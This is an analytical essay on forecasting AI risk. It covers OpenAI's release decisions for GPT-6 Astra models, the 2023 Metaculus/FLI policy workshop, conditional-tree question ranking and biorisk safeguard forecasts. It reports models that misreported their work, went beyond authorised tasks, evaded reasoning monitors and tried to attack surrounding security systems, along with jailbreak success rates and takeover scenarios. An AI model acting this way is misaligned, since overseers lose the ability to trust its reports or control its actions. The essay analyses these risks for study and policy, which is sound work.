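On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability, one level above High. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessment. It then tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

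By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting known software flaws. The answers might have been in Astra's training data, as can happen in backtesting, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, and also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system in expert-led trials. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and began releasing Astra two days later.

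These statements contain a capability test and a threshold judgement, but no forecast of consequences.

| | Question | OpenAI's answer for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What can the model do under set conditions? | 100% on ExploitBench |
| Threshold judgement | Do the results put the model in a category defined beforehand? | "Cannot rule out" Critical on 7 August; meets Critical on 1 September |
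| Forecast of consequences | How likely is a given harm if the company releases, and if it waits? | No probability for either option |

"Cannot rule out" is as vague as the "distinct possibility" that Tetlock complains about, and could mean 5% or 60%. The vagueness may not matter for a precaution, because OpenAI treated being unable to rule out the danger as reason enough to act. It matters more in the claim about safeguards, which is a claim about consequences but has no defined outcome, deadline or probability, so nobody could determine whether it was right.

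A forecast would combine the test results with other estimates. In an invented example, the risk that Astra causes a $100 million incident within a year is the product of three probabilities: that the model has Critical capability (40%), that a skilled attacker then gets past the safeguards (10%), and that this attacker then causes damage on that scale that would not otherwise have happened (20%). The risk is therefore 0.8%. If tests made it certain that the model had Critical capability, the risk would rise to 2%, and safeguards that halved the attacker's chance of getting past them would then lower it to 1%. The third probability depends on how many attackers there are, what other tools they have and how fast defenders repair flaws, so no test of the model can measure it.

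Even a test of the safeguards doesn't directly forecast how often attackers will succeed. When OpenAI tried a set of jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, compared with two in five for Sol, nearly a fivefold improvement. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time with Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰) and 99.5% of the time with Sol, less than a twofold improvement. Attempts aren't really independent, and OpenAI has further defences, including monitoring that covers more of a suspicious user's activity. A forecaster would have to estimate how often those defences stop a persistent attacker.

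A simulation is the closest thing to a forecast in OpenAI's case for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding tool, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If both models faced the same tasks, this avoids the confounding that distorts comparisons between actual releases. But it measures only how often flags occur for a given amount of work. If people give Astra three times as much work as they gave Sol, the number of serious flags will still rise by about half at the same rate.

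OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. If the flags came from monitors that read this reasoning, some of the apparent improvement may be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI responds that Astra also respected restrictions better than Sol in other tests.

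OpenAI could limit both who got access to GPT-6 Astra and which functions they could use. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. That restriction probably did more for safety than the brief period of early access, because a few days can reveal only failures that happen often. If one organisation in a thousand would suffer a serious failure in its first week, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such failure among 50 organisations in that week.

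### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain also said that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

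Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible shortcut. OpenAI already knew something about how the earlier model behaved among real users, and a new model that behaves similarly in tests will probably cause similar problems. The earlier model's record provides a base rate for those problems, but it covers less than four weeks of public use, which is far too short to reveal rare disasters. Under a standard of "no worse than the last one", total harm can also still grow as people use the models more and trust them with more important work.

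This standard also doesn't cover what happens while a company waits, which OpenAI had asked its forecasters about before releasing GPT-4. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest for business customers between OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic. Some of those customers may have moved to Anthropic during the gap, and whether that made anyone safer depends on how Anthropic's models compare with OpenAI's. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of the model's behaviour, but gives no forecast of the consequences of either decision.

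The day after the GPT-6.2 release, OpenAI published a fuller account of its approach, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI now requires "safety cases" during training and accepts that they will slow its releases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because the argument is about what will happen in use, it would be a natural place to state the probability of each serious harm and let independent forecasters challenge those estimates.

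### Risks that begin before release

Forecasts that start from a model's release date can start too late. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, followed from OpenAI's decision to run a cyber evaluation. Seven months earlier, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a high cyber risk. The assumption was sound, and the company treated a model as High the following February. But it concerned what models could do, and forecasting the chance that a test would go wrong needs a separate question, such as "Will an AI agent under evaluation gain unauthorised access to another organisation's systems by the end of 2026?" Companies run many evaluations and can count their near misses, so forecasters would have a better base rate for this than for most disasters.

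After the breach, OpenAI built a simulated version of the evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Some risk remains even when a model makes no attempts in testing. A model that makes such an attempt in 3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of making none in 100 independent tests (0.97¹⁰⁰), yet it would make about 30 in a thousand similar tasks. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous during internal testing than they would have been in those products.

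eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the incident in August by acknowledging that its safety rules were out of date, starting to rewrite them and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Another incident in September led it to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Both pauses followed incidents, rather than a forecast reaching an agreed level.

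Keeping a model private may become more common. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models may never reach the public. People at the companies are discussing whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training more advanced ones, though neither company has adopted either as a general policy. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk. A board would need forecasts for at least four options: release, delay, internal use only, and no further training.

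### Forecasts that stay private

Some companies may already have forecasts that they don't publish. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, says its work has informed decisions about frontier AI companies' policies for scaling up their models' capabilities, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. It also reports contacts with the Congressional Budget Office, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its partnerships on AI risk have mostly concerned biological and cyber threats and the safeguards against them. The institute says confidentiality prevents it from sharing most details.

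Forecasters who work privately, bound by confidentiality, can see a company's test results before giving a probability. This is an advantage because conditional forecasts mislead when the company knows something the forecaster doesn't. The institute's chief executive also argues that forecasts of a policy's effects are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them, which is consistent with the difficulties of decision markets.

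As a result, outsiders can't check whether the forecasts were accurate or improved any decision. One critic objected that saying forecasting informed a policy is no evidence of a benefit. The chief executive agreed, and said the institute shows its case studies to its funders and has them assess the value. Funders are a fairly weak check, since they have already chosen to back the work. The chief executive also conceded that fitting policy forecasts to what decision-makers need remains a big challenge, and that most attempts are only a few years old.

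The institute has a public example, though it concerns grants rather than a model release. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament in its public announcement. The institute says the funder told it that the forecasts played a role. Outsiders can therefore connect a forecast to a decision, which they can't do from OpenAI's single paragraph about GPT-4.

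## The 2023 workshop that forecast the effects of AI policies

OpenAI never published the probabilities it collected before releasing GPT-4. In spring 2023, soon after the release, another group of forecasters and experts published numerical forecasts of the effects of AI policies. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a six-month pause in leading AI development. They wanted to know which US policies would most reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Aldred (2023) reports the results in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*.

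### From scenarios to paired questions

The organisers began by writing four scenarios for 2030, which differ in how fast AI improves, whether one system pulls ahead of the rest, and whether companies and countries cooperate.

- In "The Pause Perdures", society has chosen to stop at roughly the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international body runs the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals.
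- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems and people hand over more and more decisions, until the human population is falling and few have noticed.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses an AI system to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Experts then named and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For the top twenty or so, the organisers and experts listed policies and agreements between companies that might matter, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Most of the questions came in pairs. Some pairs were about the chance of a policy with and without a certain event happening first, and others were about the chance of an outcome with and without a policy.

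About 20 people took part, in teams that each included technical experts, policy experts and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters. Each question got five or six forecasts on average, and Aldred reports the median. He warns that the numbers have "low to moderate resilience", so a good argument or a new fact might have changed them a lot.

### Would restrictions stop AI agents improving themselves?

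The workshop's main result concerns programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which were then about a month old. These programs run a language model in a loop, so that it can set itself tasks and call itself again to carry them out. Participants worried that such an agent would rewrite its "wrapper", the program around the model, and then use the better wrapper to make further improvements. One possible policy was to stop models from calling their own APIs, the interfaces software uses to send them requests. Another was an export control that would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a model above a set level of power.

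| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Chance of self-improvement with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | 67% | 90% |
| API restrictions and export controls together | 5% | 60% | 90% |

The participants evidently thought that restrictions would help, that agents would probably improve themselves anyway, and that the government was very unlikely to act. If API restrictions caused the whole 23-point gap, a campaign that raised the chance of restrictions from 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. Aldred concludes that anyone seriously worried about self-improving agents could have a high impact through such a campaign.

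Some self-improvement may be harmless, such as an agent writing itself a better to-do list. The workshop put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 2%. Assuming the self-improvement forecasts also refer to 2030, only about one case of self-improvement in 44 would end in such a catastrophe, even if self-improvement caused all of them. API restrictions would then cut the risk of catastrophe by about half a percentage point, much less than the 23-point cut in the chance of self-improvement. With 800 million lives at stake, that would still be an enormous benefit.

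The medians also don't show how many participants expected the policy to work. The following five invented forecasts give exactly the published result.

| Forecaster | Without restrictions | With restrictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| B | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| C | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| D | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| E | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
| Median | 90% | 67% | 1 point |

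Four of these five people think the restrictions would hardly matter, yet the medians differ by 23 points. A policymaker would want to see each person's pair of answers, or at least the median of the differences, but Aldred gives neither.

Five people are also too few to estimate a larger group's median forecast precisely. If the five are a random draw from all similar forecasters, there is about a 94% chance (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵) that the larger group's median lies between their lowest and highest answers. In the invented example, that range is 49% to 97% for the forecast with restrictions. The range between the second-lowest and second-highest answers is narrower, but has only a 62.5% chance of containing the larger group's median.

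The fall from 90% to 67% reflects export controls as well as API restrictions, so export controls may contribute more than the further fall to 60% suggests. The 67% covers every future with API restrictions, and by the participants' own numbers five in seven of those futures also have export controls. For the average to be 67%, the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone must be 84.5%, since (5 × 60 + 2 × 84.5) / 7 = 67. API restrictions alone would then lower the chance by only 5.5 points. But the 84.5% is sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, and would be 76% if the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%. These are also conditional forecasts, so part of the gap may reflect other precautions that a government willing to pass such rules would take.

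Aldred gives no deadline for self-improvement and no test for whether it has happened, so nobody can score the 90% forecast. A Metaculus question from the same month, *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (NMorrison, 2023), did have a deadline. Its 226 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and it resolved as No. Both forecasts could be right, because the Metaculus question covers two months and the 90% forecast may cover years.

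### Would a catastrophe lead to restrictions?

Another pair of questions was about what might lead to a policy. Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict the computing power used in training runs by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that a "warning shot" might win support for proposals that had seemed politically impossible.

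The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior politician or national security adviser from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. Participants estimated an 80% chance of such an event by 2030. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a wave of AI fraud might qualify if a minister publicly expressed concern about it.

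It also makes the 20-point gap harder to interpret. Politicians who already worry about AI are more likely both to comment on an accident and to support restrictions, so a "catastrophe" is partly a sign that the government was already inclined to act. A campaigner who attributed the gap to the disaster itself would probably overestimate a disaster's effect.

The two forecasts are barely consistent with the workshop's other numbers. Participants gave restrictions on computing power a 15% chance by 2027, so the overall chance by 2025 can't be higher than 15%. That overall chance equals 10% plus 20% of the chance of a moderate catastrophe before then, so the chance of a catastrophe can't exceed 25%. If it were 25%, there would be no chance of the restrictions arriving in 2025 or 2026.

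The United States did not cap training runs by 2025. If no moderate catastrophe had happened by then, the 10% forecast applies and has a Brier score of 0.01. If one had, the 30% forecast applies and has a score of 0.09. Both are good scores, but the workshop's score depends on what counts as a moderate catastrophe.

Participants also expected restrictions on computing power to have the side effect of increasing competition. They gave a 68% chance of more than ten companies or other groups at the forefront of AI in 2030 with restrictions, against 51% without, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. More competitors could intensify the race, but the group that discussed this thought that slower progress would outweigh that effect. Another result gives a median of four groups at the forefront of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the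 industrial revolution did), with an upper quartile of seven. This is hard to reconcile with a 51% chance of more than ten. The questions may refer to different dates, or a different handful of people may have answered each one.

### How the forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check four of the workshop's forecasts, though the wording prevents a clear verdict on two of them.

| Forecast | Median | Outcome |
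|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes if a temporary requirement counts, no if it had to last until 2026 |
| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes |
| Both major candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain capabilities development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Depends on what counts as a constraint |

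**Reporting of training runs.** President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, less than six months after Aldred's report. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies developing powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). Until the government set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In January 2024 the Biden administration announced that it had begun to compel these reports.

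President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, 2025). In June 2026 he issued his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

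The requirement lasted about a year and ended before 2026. "By 2026" most naturally means at any time before then, and on that reading the participants were much too pessimistic. But a policymaker choosing which rule to fight for in 2023 also needed to know how long a rule would last after a change of president, which the published forecasts don't cover.

**An open-source GPT-4.** Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and reported that the largest version was competitive with GPT-4. Some programmers don't consider Meta's licence open source because of its restrictions, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a fully permissive licence in January 2025. A related Metaculus question, on whether there would be a frontier open-source model on 1 January, resolved as No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. If "the open source ecosystem" includes large companies, the event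 happened about two years before the deadline.

Donald Trump had two presidential debates in 2024, one against Joe Biden and one against Kamala Harris. Harris said in passing that America should win the race on AI and quantum computing. Trump replied about computer chips and did not address AI, so it seems unlikely that both candidates discussed it meaningfully.

**A joint statement by three labs.** The strongest case for Yes is the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a dozen other companies signed around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise might never constrain any of them.

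Two events in September 2026 came closer to the spirit of the question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026), but the two companies committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside them. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which obliges a company to hold back a model. A strict judge would not accept either event, but could not answer No until the end of the year.

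The 50% forecast for the joint statement has a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way the question resolves. The other three forecasts average 0.16 if the reporting requirement had to last until 2026, and 0.40 if a temporary requirement counts. With so few questions, the interpretation of one ambiguous phrase determines whether the participants did clearly better or clearly worse than someone who answers 50% every time.

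### Finding the questions that matter

The workshop relied on experts' judgement to choose which developments to ask about. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a more systematic method. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) ask which near-term events would most change someone's estimate of a distant risk. A **conditional tree** is a diagram of such events, with the revised estimate at the end of each branch. Their "ultimate question" about the distant risk is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they define as the world's population falling below 5,000.

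They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. An interview went as follows:

1. The interviewee stated a probability of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. He or she brainstormed events that might happen by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.
3. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more concrete and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened.
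4. The interviewer repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, assuming that the earlier events had happened.

Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas became a top-ranked question. The institute's staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with rules for resolving them. The workshop's term "moderate catastrophe" had most needed rules of this kind. Under one of the questions, AI systems count as having disempowered people if, for example, they keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

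### The value of a question

McCaslin and colleagues measure a question's value by how far a forecaster expects the answer to move his or her estimate. Let U be extinction and c the event in the question. The value of information is

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c) ‖ P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

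KL(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A question therefore scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. People who start out almost certain have little left to learn, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the highest value possible for that person, which is the value of learning whether U itself will happen:

maximum = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)).

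The resulting percentage is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer should remove, on average.

One superforecaster in the study put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the disempowerment event at 0.5%, but would raise the risk to 10% if the event happened. Half of the total risk therefore lies in futures with the event (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and without it the risk falls to about 0.05%. The calculation is

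- if the event happens: 0.005 × 0.3666 = 0.00183
- if it does not: 0.995 × 0.00015 = 0.00015
- total: 0.00198, out of a maximum of 0.00791, or 25%.

For comparison, an event that has a 40% chance of happening but would raise the same person's risk only from 0.1% to 0.11% has about 0.04% of the maximum value.

### Which questions came out on top

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used these and other ratings to pick a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%, and the two groups valued quite different questions.

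| Event | Value to superforecasters | Value to experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI keeps many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
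| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, spending on computing is high, experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters would learn most from visible harm, while experts would learn most from signs of whether anyone can align powerful AI. The power-seeking question looks like the best choice for a government that wants evidence that could persuade both groups. It ranked fairly high with both, and its ranking among superforecasters was the most stable when the researchers resampled their answers.

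McCaslin and colleagues also had superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. A popular question on restricting computing power, the policy at the centre of much of the workshop, scored just 0.13% for informativeness. Questions designed to be informative should do better, since popular questions have other purposes, but the size of the difference suggests that people who want forecasts to guide policy shouldn't simply use the platforms' popular questions.

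The ranking is much less reliable. The 25% in the worked example is one superforecaster's answer to the disempowerment question. All eight superforecasters' answers average 3.6%, but the other seven average only about 0.5%. No difference in value between individual questions was statistically significant in either group. The filtering may also have discarded good questions. One question that the researchers added at random from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems buying things on their own, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

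A deeper problem is that the method measures how much people expect to change their minds, which they may misjudge. In a follow-up survey some months later, two superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, before any of the events the survey asked about could have settled the matter. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent news or the exercise itself may have caused the increases. They propose asking participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, which would show whether people update as they said they would.

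Even a perfect measure of a question's value would not show how useful the question is for making a decision. The superforecasters would on average become less worried if no capable, aligned AI existed by 2070, presumably because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI at all. That inference is sensible, but it would be a bad reason to stop work on alignment. An answer can also be informative without changing what anyone does. If a government will restrict AI only when the risk exceeds 5%, a question that might move its estimate from 1% to 3% won't affect that choice.

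With the workshop's numbers, the formula can make a promising policy look unimportant. Learning whether the United States will adopt API restrictions would remove only about 3.4% of the uncertainty about self-improving agents, largely because adoption has only a 7% chance. An observer deciding what to watch can reasonably ignore the policy, but a legislator who could get it adopted should care much more about the 23-point difference and how much of it the policy would actually cause.

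## Forecasts of biological risk and of the safeguards against it

Many of the 2023 workshop's forecasts will be impossible to score, because the organisers left important outcomes without a clear definition or a deadline. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study that largely avoids this problem. It concerns the risk that AI will help somebody start an epidemic. Biologists have long been able to modify viruses, but the work often fails, and finding out why takes expertise. A chatbot that gave amateurs good advice might let many more people modify viruses successfully. A company with a capable new model therefore needs to know how much releasing it would raise the risk of an epidemic, and how much safeguards would lower that risk.

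### One outcome under many conditions

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which tests in early 2026 had shown that large language models (LLMs) had a particular capability. The institute also asked them how safeguards would change the risk.

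| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but both sets of safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that 78% of the experts had a doctorate and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some were faculty at leading molecular biology laboratories, and others worked at think tanks.

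Oddly, the median expert thought a high test score was slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus. A test score only suggests that AI might help people in a laboratory, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that it does. The medians are imprecise, so the difference may mean nothing. Or some experts may have taken the score as a sign that AI would help trained biologists, who are already much closer than novices to being able to cause harm.

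### What the safeguards would achieve

The institute asked about two sets of safeguards. The first would require AI companies to keep frontier models proprietary, with private weights, and to protect them against jailbreaks. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. According to TIME, no law required those companies to screen orders when the study came out.

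With both sets of safeguards in place, the median forecast falls from 1.25% to 0.4%. The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the capability added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The institute also tried a milder scenario, in which AI enables 10% of non-experts to make the virus, and the safeguards again brought the forecast close to the baseline.

The 0.4% forecast is conditional on legislators acting and every developer of a frontier model keeping its weights private. No company could achieve this by itself, because its board can protect its own model against jailbreaks but cannot stop a competitor from publishing the weights of its model.

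It would also help the board to know what each set of safeguards achieves alone. The institute's written summary gives only a combined figure, which is consistent with very different individual effects. Suppose that screening alone would cut the risk to 0.5% and safeguards on models alone would cut it to 1.1%. The companies' own measures would then remove only 0.15 points, and lobbying for a screening law might be the most useful thing they could do. If the figures were reversed, the companies could remove most of the added risk on their own.

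### From a change in risk to expected deaths

This design is useful for making decisions because it measures the danger and the remedy on the same scale. A board or a minister can compare a capability that adds 0.95 points of annual risk with safeguards that remove 0.85. Neither OpenAI's summary of its GPT-4 forecasts nor the workshop's results allow this comparison.

Weighing the safeguards against their cost requires one more assumption, about how many people an epidemic would kill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes 2.5 million deaths if an attack grows into an epidemic, with a plausible range from 100,000 to 10 million. Applying his figure to the institute's forecasts gives:

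- at the baseline, 0.3% × 2.5 million = 7,500 expected deaths a year
- with the influenza capability, 1.25% × 2.5 million = 31,250
- with the capability and both sets of safeguards, 0.4% × 2.5 million = 10,000

The safeguards would prevent 21,250 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them nobody would die in such an epidemic, with or without the safeguards. The result depends heavily on the assumed death toll. The safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 85,000 if it killed 10 million.

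Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion of damage. At that rate, the safeguards would be worth roughly $177 billion a year. A company whose own measures contributed a hundredth of the benefit could justify spending more than $1 billion a year on them. Even if the experts overestimated the benefit tenfold, the safeguards would be worth about $18 billion a year, which a government could compare with the cost of screening and of keeping models closed.

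Righetti also estimates the risk itself by a different method. He considers only attacks by one person or a very small group. His model multiplies six estimates: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would avoid being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Suppose AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers to plan. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. (Multiplying the central figures gives more, about 3,750 and 25,000, because Righetti reports the middle result of simulations in which the inputs vary.)

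Splitting the risk up this way lets critics say which estimate they reject. Someone who thinks almost nobody with the skill would want to start an epidemic can change that estimate and keep the others. Righetti's results broadly agree with the institute's, but this is weaker support than it looks, because he drew partly on data from a forecasting survey and the institute helped him run his own survey.

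All of these figures for safeguards are conditional forecasts, so part of the difference between the forecasts with and without safeguards may come from other things a government that requires screening would do, such as watching laboratories more closely. The institute limited this problem by fixing what AI could do in each scenario, which the workshop had not done. As with the workshop, though, the difference between two medians may not match the effect the typical expert expected the safeguards to have.

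### How much the forecasters disagreed

Forecasters disagree widely, which the medians don't show. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a later survey in which the institute asked 77 people nearly the same baseline question, except that an outbreak now also counted if it caused $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, the middle half of the answers ranges from 125 to 25,000 expected deaths a year.

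A board that wants to reduce expected deaths but can't tell which forecasters are right should use the average probability instead of the median. The average must be at least 0.325%, since a quarter of the forecasters gave 1% or more and another quarter gave between 0.3% and 1%. It could be much higher, and would be above 0.7% if only four of the 77 answered 10%. A few people with extreme views can therefore influence an estimate of expected deaths more than all the others combined, which is one reason to be wary of very small probabilities.

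Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review his estimates. Their median estimate was 8,000 expected deaths a year in the scenario with capable AI, but the range they considered plausible ran from 550 to 250,000. A safeguard that costs $20 billion a year could be clearly worthwhile or a waste of money, depending on where in that range the true figure lies.

In the 2025 study, experts and generalists gave similar answers about how AI would change the risk. The two groups were further apart in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biorisk expert in the tournament put the long-run risk of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.8%. For human extinction from the same cause, the figures were 1% and 0.01%. The two groups may find it easier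 to agree about the risk of an epidemic in a particular year than about the risk of human extinction at some unspecified time.

What happens in 2028 is unlikely to show who was right, because even a 1.5% risk leaves a 98.5% chance of a year without such an epidemic. But the forecasters also predicted how soon a language model would match top virologists and how much such models would help novices in a real laboratory, two earlier steps whose outcomes are now known.

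### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of difficult questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The institute asked participants when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most of them, answering between December 2024 and February 2025, expected this after 2030. According to TIME, they didn't know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, was already testing AI systems for this capability. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists.

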